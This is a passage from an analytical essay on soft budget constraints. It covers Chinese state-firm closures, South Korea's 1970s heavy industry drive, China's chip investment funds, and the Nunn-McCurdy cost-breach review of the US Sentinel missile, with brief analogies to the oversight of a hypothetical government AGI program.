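Local poverty cannot fully explain the closures, because they were still rare in the early 1990s, more than a decade after China had devolved much of its public finance. Until then, local officials could often get money from the nearest state bank branch. A 1994 tax reform moved revenue to the central government, a 1995 law gave the central bank more protection from local pressure, and in 1998 the central bank replaced its provincial branches with nine regional ones. Counties increasingly had to use their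 own money to rescue factories. Meanwhile, private and rural firms were taking customers from state firms, so each rescue was likely to cost more than the last.

Bank reform could also have made things worse. Maskin and Xu noted that the threat of dismissal over bad loans gives bank managers another reason to keep lending to failing firms. Buying the bad loans, as China did, removes that reason, but the banks may then count on the government to buy them out again.

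Refusing to rescue failing firms was still politically very difficult. In 2002 tens of thousands of workers protested in the northeastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang. But the national leadership had publicly committed itself to the policy, so a local official who closed a factory was following the party's instructions. From 1998 the government also set up centers that paid many laid-off workers a small allowance for up to three years, which made it easier to close a firm without leaving its workers with nothing. The government kept refusing to rescue small firms, which continued to close at a rate of 15.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2012.

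### The firms that stayed protected

The 15 percent of firms that remained in state hands had employed 41 percent of the workers in 1998. They included the big steel and car makers, which the government combined into a few conglomerates. The party kept the power to appoint the conglomerates' senior executives, so anyone who would have had to refuse them money was a close colleague of the people who had chosen their managers. The government also helped some large firms directly while small ones were closing. In about 580 cases it arranged for creditors to exchange debt for shares, with the debt totaling roughly 400 billion yuan.

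The state firms that survived became more productive. Between 1998 and 2007, their output per worker rose from about 60 to 75 percent of the level in comparable private firms. Their output per unit of capital rose only from about 35 to 47 percent, and Hsieh and Song found little further progress by 2012. One would expect this pattern if large state firms had learned to economize on workers but could still get capital too easily, although it doesn't prove that they expected rescue.

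Later reforms did not remove this advantage. When the government made it easier for banks to enter new cities, the new banks lent more. However, *Rise of Bank Competition*, an analysis of individual loans, shows that they preferred inefficient state firms to more productive private ones. Lending to a state firm was safer because the banks expected the government to stand behind it. Several lenders therefore add little discipline if they all rely on the same guarantor. In *Restructuring and Reform*, Naughton (2016) described policy on state firms and local debt in the mid-2010s as inconsistent and unsuccessful.

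The leniency may extend beyond money. After China tightened its controls on sulfur dioxide, heavily polluting cities generally cut their emissions, but cities with many state-owned firms did not. This is closer to a soft safety gate than to a soft budget, because officials failed to enforce an existing rule on firms they wanted to protect.

All of this evidence predates China's property slump, which began in 2021 and cut local governments' income from land sales. Local governments may now be less able to rescue firms, or may have returned to relying on state banks.

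### Justin Yifu Lin's explanation

The Chinese economist Justin Yifu Lin thinks that the state rescues firms because it has given them duties that no firm could carry out at a profit. He thinks Kornai, who emphasized the paternalism of socialist states towards their firms, mistook the cause of soft budgets. Tan and Lin (1999) set out an early version of Lin's argument in *Policy Burdens, Accountability, and the Soft Budget Constraint*. A strategic burden is a duty to operate in an industry that the state considers vital but that does not suit the economy, such as advanced machinery in a country with little capital. A social burden is a duty such as keeping on more workers than the firm needs.

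The state can pay for such duties without softening a firm's budget if it knows what they cost. For a duty that costs 60 million yuan a year, it could pay exactly that and let the firm fail if it lost more. But suppose the firm loses 100 million, 60 million from the duty and 40 million from bad management. The ministry sees only the total, and the manager blames all of it on the duty. If the ministry pays too little, a firm it considers essential may close, so it pays the 100 million. The manager then has little reason to reduce the 40 million.

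*Viability, Economic Transition and Reflection on Neoclassical Economics* (Lin, 2004) uses Japanese farms to show that a soft budget constraint does not require state ownership. Families own and work most of these farms, so there is no conflict between owner and manager, but the farms depend on subsidies and tariffs because Japan has little land and high wages. Lin concluded that selling a state firm would not harden its budget if the firm kept its policy duties. The sale could make matters worse, because a private owner can legally keep part of a subsidy that a state manager could take only by risking a corruption charge. *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint* (Lin and Li, 2008) reaches the same result with a formal model, in which a private firm with such duties demands more from the government than a state firm would.

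### Testing the two accounts

Lixing Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, compared the two explanations using survey data that followed Chinese firms over several years. He found evidence that the duty to maintain employment softened budgets, but not that government ownership did. This is the best evidence for Lin's account, but it concerns a social burden, and a strategic one may work differently. It also does not count against the commitment model, which does not depend on who owns the firm.

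Other evidence suggests that ownership matters less than Kornai's early work implied. In *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?*, Harrison, Meyer and colleagues found that privatized Chinese firms still received more government support than firms that had always been private. Lin pointed out that subsidies in Eastern Europe did not fall after privatization and sometimes rose. This is weaker evidence, because those economies were collapsing and their governments had many reasons to help firms.

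Lin's claim about information has some support too. In *Does External Monitoring from the Government Improve the Performance of State-Owned Enterprises?*, Li and Zhang (2021) found that managers of Chinese state firms took less for themselves in purchasing and shirked less in running production after a nationwide policy change strengthened government monitoring. So part of the firms' poor performance came from their managers rather than their duties, and closer monitoring could reduce it.

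The broad pattern of China's closures fits both accounts. Small firms had fewer strategic duties, as Lin would emphasize, but they also depended on local governments with little money, as the commitment model requires. The timing also fits both, because the government restricted local access to bank credit in the same years that it began to take over support for laid-off workers. Hungary's figures are also consistent with both, since the prices that officials imposed on firms were a kind of burden.

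The two explanations probably work together. A strategic duty gives the state a reason to keep a firm alive, and poor information prevents it from knowing how much the duty should cost. But a state could announce a fixed payment and refuse to pay more. Lin's account needs something like the commitment problem to explain why firms do not believe such an announcement.

If Lin is right, handing a government AGI program to a private contractor would not harden its budget constraint. The program would have a strategic duty from the start, and its managers could attribute overruns to security rules, safety testing or the demands of the AGI race. The government could ask them to account for those costs separately, but it would have trouble checking the figures, especially if a merger had left it with no other supplier for comparison.

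## South Korea's heavy industry drive and China's chip funds

South Korea's heavy industry drive of the 1970s looks like the kind of policy Lin warns against. The government pushed firms, for national defense, into industries that foreign lenders thought unsuitable for a poor country. Yet several of those industries became internationally competitive. China has supported its chip industry for similar reasons since 2014, with much more money and less settled results.

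### Cheap credit for steel and ships

In 1969 US President Richard Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more to defend themselves. South Korea had no real arms industry, and its first attempts at making weapons had failed partly because the materials were poor. In January 1973 President Park Chung Hee, who had recently given himself near-dictatorial powers, announced a drive to build up steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

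The World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank had already blocked one such project, a large steel mill, in 1969. The World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel (Lane, 2025, *Manufacturing Revolutions*). The government found another funder and built the mill at Pohang largely with Japanese money. The mill made a profit in its first year, so the lenders were probably wrong.

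The drive's main tool was cheap credit. The government controlled the commercial banks, and subsidized "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. Foreign loans were even cheaper, but firms needed government approval to take them. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, found 369 foreign loan contracts in manufacturing between 1973 and 1979, with an average interest rate of 9 percent. Unofficial domestic lenders charged 30 to 40 percent. Inflation in South Korea averaged 14.5 percent, so while the exchange rate stayed fixed, a firm with a foreign loan paid a real interest rate of about minus 5 percent.

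State-controlled banks guaranteed these loans from foreign banks. The foreign banks therefore had little reason to ask whether a factory would ever be profitable, so any pressure on the borrower had to come from someone other than the lender.

### Support in exchange for performance

The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that South Korea differed from most developing countries in the discipline its government imposed on the private firms it subsidized. In *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), published in The American Prospect, she wrote that many governments gave subsidies away, whereas South Korea, Japan and Taiwan gave them in exchange for results, above all exports.

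Before 1973, loans were tied directly to exports. An exporter in any industry could borrow almost automatically against a letter of credit, in which a foreign buyer's bank promised to pay for the goods. Officials also negotiated export targets with firms, and Park reviewed the results at monthly meetings. Loans to heavy industry were tied less closely to exports, because a steelworks needs its loan years before it can export anything. The overall targets for the drive were still about exports. Park wanted exports of $10 billion a year by the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*, and his planners wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of exports by 1980. South Korea passed the first target in 1977, with some help from dollar inflation, but did not reach the second until about 1983.

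Park's officials could enforce the targets because they controlled almost everything a large firm needed. If a firm ignored the plan, its bank might not renew its loans and the tax office might inspect its returns. The government also decided who could enter an industry, and usually let in at least two firms. When the carmaker Shinjin went bankrupt in the 1970s, the government transferred its holdings to Daewoo. It dealt similarly with the country's largest cement producer, which had tried to improve an old technology instead of adopting a new one.

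According to Amsden, the South Korean government never let the factories themselves go to waste. This partly solves the commitment problem because the government, unlike the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, could take a project away from its owner and have someone else finish it. The owner lost the private benefit without the government losing the factory.

The system was far from impartial. The new owners were often friends of the government, and the cement works went to a group owned by an elder of the ruling party. In 1985 the government dismantled the Kukje group, officially because of its debts, but many Koreans believed that its chairman had offended the president by donating too little. Amsden acknowledged the corruption but thought that the favored firms had mostly earned their favors. She based this on about 35 enterprises. She did not trust figures for return on investment,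 so she judged the firms by their production and operations, using measures such as reject rates and wasted material. This is good evidence that the firms were well run, but weaker evidence that fear of losing support was the reason.

Lane argues that when an invasion seemed possible, Park's planners chose the industries themselves and lobbying had little influence, which is one reason the government might have been strict. A security threat therefore does not always soften discipline. Park needed steel good enough for weapons, and supporting a firm that could not make it would not have helped him.

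### What recent studies measured

Lane compared the industries the government targeted with the rest of manufacturing in each year up to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the drive. If they would have kept growing at similar rates without the policy, the gap that opened after 1973 measures its effect.

By this measure, the drive raised output in the targeted industries by 128 percent relative to the others. A coarser classification that goes back further gives about 77 percent. Relative to the other industries, output per worker in the targeted ones rose by 17 percent and prices fell by almost 10 percent.

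Lane also measured comparative advantage by dividing a product's share of South Korea's exports by its share of world exports. A figure above 1 means the country specializes in the product. Before 1973, the targeted industries averaged 0.4 and the others 1.27. The drive made a targeted industry about 11 percentage points more likely to pass 1. The effect on exports was strongest in the 1980s, after Park had been assassinated and his successors had ended the special interest rates. Firms that depended entirely on cheap loans would have declined then.

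Choi and Levchenko compared firms in heavy industry with firms in other sectors, first in regions where the government had built industrial complexes and then elsewhere. Firms that had received twice as much subsidized credit in the 1970s grew faster for decades, though only by about 0.3 percentage points a year from 1982 to 2009. They estimate, using a model, that South Koreans would have been 3 to 4 percent worse off without the drive, mainly because firms learned by producing. This estimate depends heavily on the model. An earlier version of the study put the gain from such learning at 22 to 31 percent, according to *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), a summary by NBER, the US research organization that published that version.

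The same summary describes a less favorable study by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, which found that individual factories became more productive during the drive but the targeted industries as a whole did not. This can happen if the weaker factories get most of the new resources. Suppose two factories have 50 workers each, and one makes 2 units per worker while the other makes 1, for an average of 1.5. If both improve by 10 percent but the better one's share falls to 36 of the 100 workers, the average is still about 1.5. Kim and colleagues estimated that productivity in the targeted industries would have been 40 percent higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not increased. They suggested that the conglomerates' privileged access to support might explain the increase.

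None of these studies tests Amsden's central claim, which is about the difference between support with conditions and support without them. They compare industries or firms that got more support with those that got less. Lane also left the cost of the drive out of his calculations.

### Rescues and conglomerates too large to fail

The government had rescued indebted firms just before the drive began. In August 1972 a presidential decree canceled firms' contracts with unofficial lenders and replaced them with new ones on easier terms. The loans that firms reported under the decree equaled 30 percent of domestic credit. The savers who had made these loans paid for much of the rescue, so it cost the government little.

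More rescues followed. In 1980 the state took over an enormous machinery plant at Changwon because it had so few orders, and sold the company only in 2000. Amsden herself thought most of the government's friends had "undoubtedly been bailed out" at least once.

Rewarding success also weakened the threat over time. A firm that did well received licenses for other industries and grew into a conglomerate, or chaebol, with many thousands of workers and debts to every large bank. A government can hand a bankrupt carmaker to a rival much more easily than it can dispose of a group that makes cars, ships and televisions. Koreans had a saying for this from the board game Go, that a big group of stones never dies. Not all of the chaebol's growth came from favoritism. An analysis published by VoxDev estimates that the three largest firms were 2.3 times as productive as others in their sectors in 1972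 and 8.8 times as productive by 2011.

Daewoo grew partly by taking over other companies' failures, including Shinjin's car business, an electronics division and, in 1978, an unfinished shipyard at Okpo. During the financial crisis of 1997, several smaller chaebol collapsed. Most of the largest then began to reduce their debts, but Daewoo borrowed more. In 1998 the government limited how much of any one group's debt financial institutions could hold, and in August 1999 creditors took control of twelve Daewoo companies, when the group owed roughly $70 billion. A court later convicted its founder, Kim Woo-choong, of fraud that included falsifying the group's accounts on a very large scale.

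Refusing to rescue Daewoo was expensive. Ordinary savers had put money into funds that held its bonds, and the government had to promise them most of their money back to stop a panic. It may have refused anyway because foreign investors and the International Monetary Fund, which had lent to South Korea in 1997, were watching to see whether it would. Daewoo's chairman, Kim Woo-choong, lost the group, but the state kept supporting part of it. General Motors bought most of the car business in 2002, while a state bank became the main owner of the shipyard, organized large rescues in 2015 and 2017, and kept control until 2023.

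### China's national chip fund

China's government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. It buys shares in chip companies instead of lending to them. The first round raised 138.7 billion yuan, and the second raised 204.1 billion in 2019. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from 19 shareholders, with the finance ministry holding about 17 percent, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). By 2021, local governments had set up other funds totaling more than 300 billion yuan.

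Three rounds of increasing size are not proof of a soft budget constraint, though they might look like repeated refinancing. Successful private investors also raise larger funds. Each round has its own capital, and the first has been selling its holdings as its investments mature. It matters more whether a company that wastes its money can count on getting more from the next round.

### The Wuhan factory that never made a chip

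Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) started in Wuhan in late 2017 with a promise to make some of China's most advanced chips. The planned investment was 128 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021). A district government paid in the first 200 million yuan. The South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* (2021) found that the private company that owned the rest of HSMC never paid the 1.8 billion yuan it had promised.

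HSMC looked more successful than it was. It hired a former research director of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, as its chief executive. In December 2019 it held a ceremony for the arrival of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, and soon used the machine as collateral for a bank loan of more than 500 million yuan. By then, a court had frozen part of HSMC's land because a builder said the company had not paid its bills.

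In July 2020 the district government reported that the first factory was unfinished and that work on the second had barely begun, so HSMC could not apply for money from the central government. The city took over the project that winter and installed new managers, but in February 2021 the company, which had not produced any chips, told its staff that it had no plans to resume work.

The refusal came while stopping was still fairly easy, because HSMC still needed many billions more before it could sell anything. The local government did not have that money, and the rule on central funding kept HSMC from getting it from Beijing. Similarly, Chinese counties stopped rescuing factories once they had to use their own money. The system was much worse at screening projects than at stopping them, since more than ten prominent government-backed chip projects reportedly failed within about two years.

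### Tsinghua Unigroup and the corruption cases

Tsinghua Unigroup was a harder case, because it was much larger and owned businesses that worked. A company belonging to Tsinghua University held 51 percent of it, and its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, controlled the rest. Zhao borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and in 2015 tried to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion. Lenders seem to have assumed the state would back a university's chip company. In November 2020 Unigroup defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond, and in July 2021 a court accepted a creditor's request to put it through bankruptcy.

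The court did not close Tsinghua Unigroup. A group of state-backed investors took it over in 2022, and its businesses kept operating. Its holdings included a large stake in Yangtze Memory, China's main producer of the flash memory used in phones. The Big Fund's second round put more money into Yangtze Memory soon afterwards. Zhao Weiguo lost his company, and in 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption.

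From July 2022, investigators also detained several executives connected with the Big Fund, including Ding Wenwu, its general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. According to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), they were still awaiting trial. The arrests show that officials were willing to punish individuals, but the government opened its largest funding round less than two years later.

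### Stopping a firm and stopping a goal

China's government has let chip companies fail and investigated its own fund managers, but it still aims to make its own chips. Similarly, Park's successors in South Korea ended the special loans in the 1980s but kept the shipyards and steelworks. Bankruptcies are therefore weak evidence of whether a state could give up the product it wanted the firms to make.

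Letting firms fail may even protect the goal, because their skilled staff and equipment move to better managers. Most of HSMC's engineers quickly found other jobs in the industry. A state that had merged its AI laboratories into a single AGI program could dismiss the program's managers, but closing the program would mean giving up the goal, at least for a time.

The Chinese program has become more selective but not smaller. In February 2026 the Big Fund was cutting its stakes in several listed chipmakers, according to Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). Cao's *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026) reports that the fund took that position in June in SMIC, the country's biggest contract chipmaker. The third round has shifted from building factories towards packaging, equipment, materials and computing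 chips, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that the state insurer China Life planned a new chip fund worth $737 million as the government called for longer-term investment. In January 2025, the central government had told supervisors not to judge the managers of government funds by the loss on a single project. That instruction could soften budget constraints, since managers have less to fear from a bad investment. It could also harden them, because a manager who can safely admit a mistake has less reason to hide it by investing more.

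### What made the export test hard to manipulate

Expert review has also failed in China's chip program. In 2003 a Shanghai researcher, Chen Jin, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin, which a panel of experts approved as a breakthrough. Chen received large government grants before an anonymous accusation in 2006 exposed it as a Motorola chip with the markings sanded off. The panel had little to lose by approving the chip, and everybody at the presentation wanted it to be real.

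Foreign customers for South Korean steel were spending their own money, could buy from Japan instead, and did not care whether Park's plan succeeded. A ministry could pressure a bank or a professor, but it could not make a Norwegian shipbuilder accept bad steel. Customs officers could count what left the port, and a firm that sold poor steel one year would have trouble selling it the next. An AGI program that writes and grades its own tests does not face this kind of outside check.

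One weakness in the comparison is that a foreign buyer's decision shows that a product is worth its price, but the government could influence that price. Amsden's *Third World Industrialization* describes both the volume and the prices of South Korea's exports as highly politicized, because the government subsidized exporters and coerced them to export. Suppose a car costs 100 to make and sells for 80 abroad but 130 at home, where the government keeps out imports. A firm that sells one in each market makes 10 overall and has strong export figures, even though it loses 20 on the car it exports. Amsden thought that most firms met their targets by improving quality and productivity. Even so, exports were a more reliable test of whether foreigners would use a product than of whether it was worth the cost of making.

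South Korea was also catching up. Its firms made things that Japanese and American firms already made, so buyers knew what good steel was and what it should cost. Chip buyers in China have lost some of this comparison, because US export controls keep out the most advanced foreign chips and machines, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they could still get. Customers who cannot buy the better product are poor judges of the local one, although they can still tell when a chip doesn't work. Frontier AI developers have no finished AGI to compare theirs with, but they can learn a good deal about what a new model can do from paying users and by comparing it with rivals' models.

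They are less likely to reveal whether it is safe, and export customers were similarly unlikely to reveal whether South Korea's factories were safe. Amsden described the country's pollution as extreme. By 1985, hundreds of people living near the metal and chemical plants at Onsan, one of the drive's industrial complexes, had fallen ill with severe pain. The plants had been meeting the requirements of their customers, who did not live in Onsan. The government disputed that the factories were the cause but moved thousands of residents away.

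## The Sentinel missile and the law on cost overruns

Officials in China and South Korea decided case by case whether to rescue a failing firm. For large US weapons programs, Congress has made termination the default. If a weapon's cost rises past a set limit, the defense secretary must end the program or certify in writing that it should continue. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that the Sentinel, its planned land-based nuclear missile, had passed that limit.

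### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

Congress passed the law in 1982 after large overruns on weapons such as the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. Its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, wanted the Pentagon to report such overruns. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service background paper last updated in 2016, quotes McCurdy's assumption that fear of a bad reaction from Congress, the public or the White House budget office would make senior officials ask whether a program was worth its new price. Senator John Tower was skeptical, and compared reporting an overrun afterwards to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

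The law applies to unit cost, which is roughly the program's total cost divided by the number of weapons. Officials compare it with the original baseline, which is the estimate from before full development began, and the current baseline, which is the latest approved revision.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
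| Critical | 25% | 50% | The program ends unless the secretary certifies it |

Passing either percentage is enough to cause a breach. Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in its defense act for 2006, because the Pentagon had been able to avoid breaches by rebaselining, which means replacing a program's cost and schedule targets with new ones. Suppose a missile's original baseline is 100, its cost rises by 20 percent three times, and officials reset the baseline after each rise. The missile ends up costing about 173 without ever being 25 percent over its current baseline. Under the 2006 rule, it has a critical breach as soon as its cost reaches 150. The change put eleven programs that had not been in breach into significant breach.

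The presumption of termination dates from 2009. To keep a program with a critical breach, the secretary must certify that it is essential to national security and that nothing cheaper would meet the military requirement. The secretary must also find that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control the cost. The secretary must then restructure the program and withdraw its most recent milestone approval. Its managers need special permission to sign new contracts until it receives a new approval.

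The Congressional Research Service calculated that 255 days could pass from the day a manager first suspects a critical breach to the certification, or 285 days at some times in the budget cycle.

A program can have a breach without overspending. The Air Force once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs. The official unit cost therefore rose 17 percent, which was a significant breach. Congress later relaxed the rules so that a program with a critical breach of this kind does not have to lose its milestone approval.

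### How Sentinel's costs grew

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, which the United States has deployed since 1970. The Air Force plans to buy 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing, to keep 400 deployed. In September 2020 the Pentagon granted the program Milestone B, the approval that moves a weapon into full engineering development. The program was then expected to cost about $77.7 billion, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*.

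In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen from $118 million to at least $162 million in 2020 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the increase at 37 percent or more, above the 25 percent that makes a breach critical. After the review that followed, the Department of Defense estimated in July that even a "reasonably modified" Sentinel program would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than estimated in 2020.

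Most of the cost growth came from the ground facilities. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of the Minuteman system, which has 450 silos and hundreds of other sites across five states. It later found that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put Sentinel's cost at more than $129 billion in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). This is probably the January 2024 estimate in more recent dollars, because GAO described it as an increase of nearly $35 billion, which implies a starting point of about $94 billion and growth of about 37 percent. The total is $12 billion below the July 2024 estimate, but that does not mean the restructuring has made Sentinel cheaper.

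William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the program on July 8, 2024, and expected a delay of at least three years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force would apparently have to cover the overrun alone. If so, Sentinel's budget was soft, but other Air Force programs would have harder budgets as a result. The Air Force faced a choice similar to that of the Chinese counties that had to choose between a factory and a road, except that it could also ask Congress for a larger budget.

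### What the lost approval changed

LaPlante also withdrew Milestone B and told the Air Force to restructure the program. The program changed as a result. In 2025 the Air Force gave up on reusing the old silos and decided to build 450 new ones. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly manage some of the construction originally assigned to Northrop Grumman, the main contractor. A single general, Dale White, now oversees Sentinel and several other major programs and reports to the deputy secretary. The new silos also required another environmental review. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported that when the Air Force announced the start of the review in October 2026, it revealed that up to 120 of the silos might go on land it does not yet own.

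But work on Sentinel never stopped. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) lists what the program did in the meantime, including two rocket motor tests in 2025, the assembly of a ground test missile and construction at two bases. The Pentagon requested another $4.6 billion for 2027. Losing Milestone B meant the Air Force no longer had permission to follow its old plan, but the program kept its money and staff.

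By December 5, 2026, the Pentagon had still not granted a new Milestone B, though an official described it as near (Wolfe 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). The re-approval is somewhat late. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force's acquisition chief at the time of the breach had expected a new baseline to take 18 to 24 months, which would have meant July 2026 at the latest. The new cost figures were not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

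Officials can revise a program's original estimate only after a critical breach, and Sentinel's new approval will bring a new baseline. If they set the baseline near $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, Sentinel will no longer count as over budget. Its cost could then rise to about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate, before another critical breach.

### Why the program itself was safe

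Congress had left the Pentagon little room to cancel Sentinel. Since 2016, it has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert, and its defense act for 2026 added that they must be spread over at least 450 silos. Without Sentinel, the Pentagon would have had to meet that requirement with Minuteman missiles. GAO has found that the Air Force may be able to operate them until 2050, although parts are becoming scarce. Air Force officials said in 2024 that they saw no viable way to extend the missiles' life for the long term.

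The law requires a review of whether a cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement, but not of whether the requirement is right. According to the Arms Control Association's *Sentinel ICBM Costs "Unacceptable and Unsustainable," Say Critics*, the review looked for alternatives that could provide 400 missiles through 2070. Few alternatives could do that, whatever their cost. Representative John Garamendi complained that the review never considered whether the country needs land-based missiles at current levels, as the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* reported. Supporters reply that land-based missiles can respond faster than submarines or bombers, but a cost review is poorly suited to settle an argument about nuclear strategy.

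The Air Force also had no alternative to Northrop Grumman, the only bidder left after Boeing dropped out of the competition in 2019. The company's contract reimburses its costs and adds a fee that shrinks if those costs run over budget, so the government bears most of the financial risk.

Sunk costs explain much less of the decision to continue. In July 2024 the Air Force had spent only a small part of the $140.9 billion and had not settled the design of the silos, so stopping would have been fairly cheap. Sentinel therefore fits Lin's account of strategic duties better than it fits the half-built project in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. In 2020 the estimate was $77.7 billion, so the Pentagon did not have to decide then whether to approve the missile at $140.9 billion. If it would have approved the missile at that price, its decision to continue was not a soft budget constraint in Dewatripont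 and Maskin's sense.

### Two definitions of the first flight

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that Sentinel would first fly in 2027. Within a day of that announcement, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) put the first flight in March 2028, about four years later than originally planned.

GAO explained the difference that July in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The first flight was originally going to be a launch from a silo. The program now plans to launch the first five missiles from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and calls the earliest of these launches the first flight. It has moved the first silo launch to between April and June 2030. The "first flight" is therefore earlier than the auditors reported in February, but the first silo launch is about two years later.

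By the definition used earlier, this milestone went soft, because officials accepted a weaker result under the same name. The change may still be good engineering, since a pad launch tests the missile without waiting for the silo design to be finished, and GAO generally wants programs to test sooner and in smaller steps. Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reports that the Air Force stacked an inert missile at its California test site in September 2026 and said the first flight test was on track for 2027. But most of Sentinel's cost growth came from the silos and launch centers, and a pad launch reveals little about those.

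### How often a breach ends a program

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), the source of the most quoted figures, counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009. Those programs were about a third of all major weapons programs in that period. Eighteen of them breached more than once, and one, a missile-warning satellite program, did so four times. People often extend the figures to 2011, when the report appeared, but the data end in 2009.

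GAO found that only one of the 18 programs with several breaches, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, was not recertified. The Pentagon also refused to recertify a Navy missile defense program that had breached once. Five more programs ended at some point after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The law may therefore have contributed to two to seven cancellations among the 47 programs. Serbu, a reporter for Federal News Radio, wrote in 2011 that the law had ended a program only once in 14 years, but GAO's finding of one covered only programs with several breaches.

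For 2007 to 2015, the Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches, 24 of them critical, across 31 programs, six of which had two breaches each. Seventeen of these breaches are also in GAO's count of 74, because the two periods overlap by three years. The service named three programs from this period that the Pentagon ended after a critical breach, only two of them since the presumption of termination became law. A few others on the list ended in the same years, but it is harder to say why.

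Twenty of the 37 breaches came after production had started. By then the Pentagon has paid for most of the development work, so finishing looks cheap compared with starting again. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, told senators in 2011, "We often don't want to kill a program, we want to get the program." He thought a breach made officials confront affordability far too late, and that the remedy was to stop starting programs the country could not afford.

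### Why low estimates pay

Kendall's remedy depends on honest early estimates, and the people who make them have reasons to aim low. In 2006 Gary Payton, who oversaw space programs for the Air Force, described how an understated cost leads to a breach. The low estimate produces a small budget, and companies bid below that budget to win the contract. The government then keeps changing the scope and schedule. Five to ten years later, it is clear that the real cost is several times the bid. By then, the officials who approved the estimate have often moved to other jobs.

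A low estimate works because of the commitment problem. Suppose a weapon is worth 120 to the Pentagon and will really cost 140. An accurate estimate would end the proposal, so its sponsors estimate 80 and get it approved. The Pentagon learns the real cost after it has spent 40. Finishing the weapon will cost another 100, which is less than the 120 it is worth, so the Pentagon finishes it. If officials could credibly promise to cancel any program that exceeded its estimate, sponsors would gain nothing by understating the cost.

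Estimates can also be too low without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three equally good designs would each cost 100, but honest estimates put them at 80, 100 and 120. The Pentagon picks the one estimated at 80, which then overruns by 25 percent and has a critical breach. Choosing by price tends to select the proposals with the most underestimated costs. Some breaches even reflect greater honesty, as several of the 11 in 2001 occurred because a new administration began to budget for independent estimators' higher figures.

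Sentinel's first estimate may have rested on an honest mistake about the condition of old silos. But the Pentagon approved full development, a step called Milestone B, before anyone had established whether the silos were usable. A 2017 RAND study found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B too early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

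In its June 2026 report, GAO also blamed the budget process. The Pentagon must secure funding years ahead, before it understands what a program will involve. Managers risk losing money to another program if they spend it slowly, so they award large contracts early. GAO wrote that programs pass their first reviews on "paperwork and promises" instead of tested products. Refusing a program should cost the least at these early reviews, but that is also when reviewers know the least, as Qian and Xu's model of research funding would predict.

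### Slipping milestones and immature technology

GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 programs with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs now expect to take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Of the 32 programs that GAO examined closely, only two had officially pushed back their delivery date by more than about a year since the previous assessment. Another eight kept their delivery date, or had none, but postponed earlier tests and production decisions.

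Such delays can be worse than openly changing the schedule. If testing starts later but the final date stays fixed, less time remains to test the weapon and repair what fails. GAO doubted that many of the final dates were realistic, so programs will more likely announce a delay late, when managers could have foreseen it. Programs under real pressure to meet the date may shorten the tests instead.

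The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how weak a check operational testing can become. Soldiers disliked the first version in operational tests, and the Army skipped those tests for the second, but it still bought almost 10,000 units of the two versions. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and the headsets are going into storage. The Army has started a new program with a different contractor to develop a replacement.

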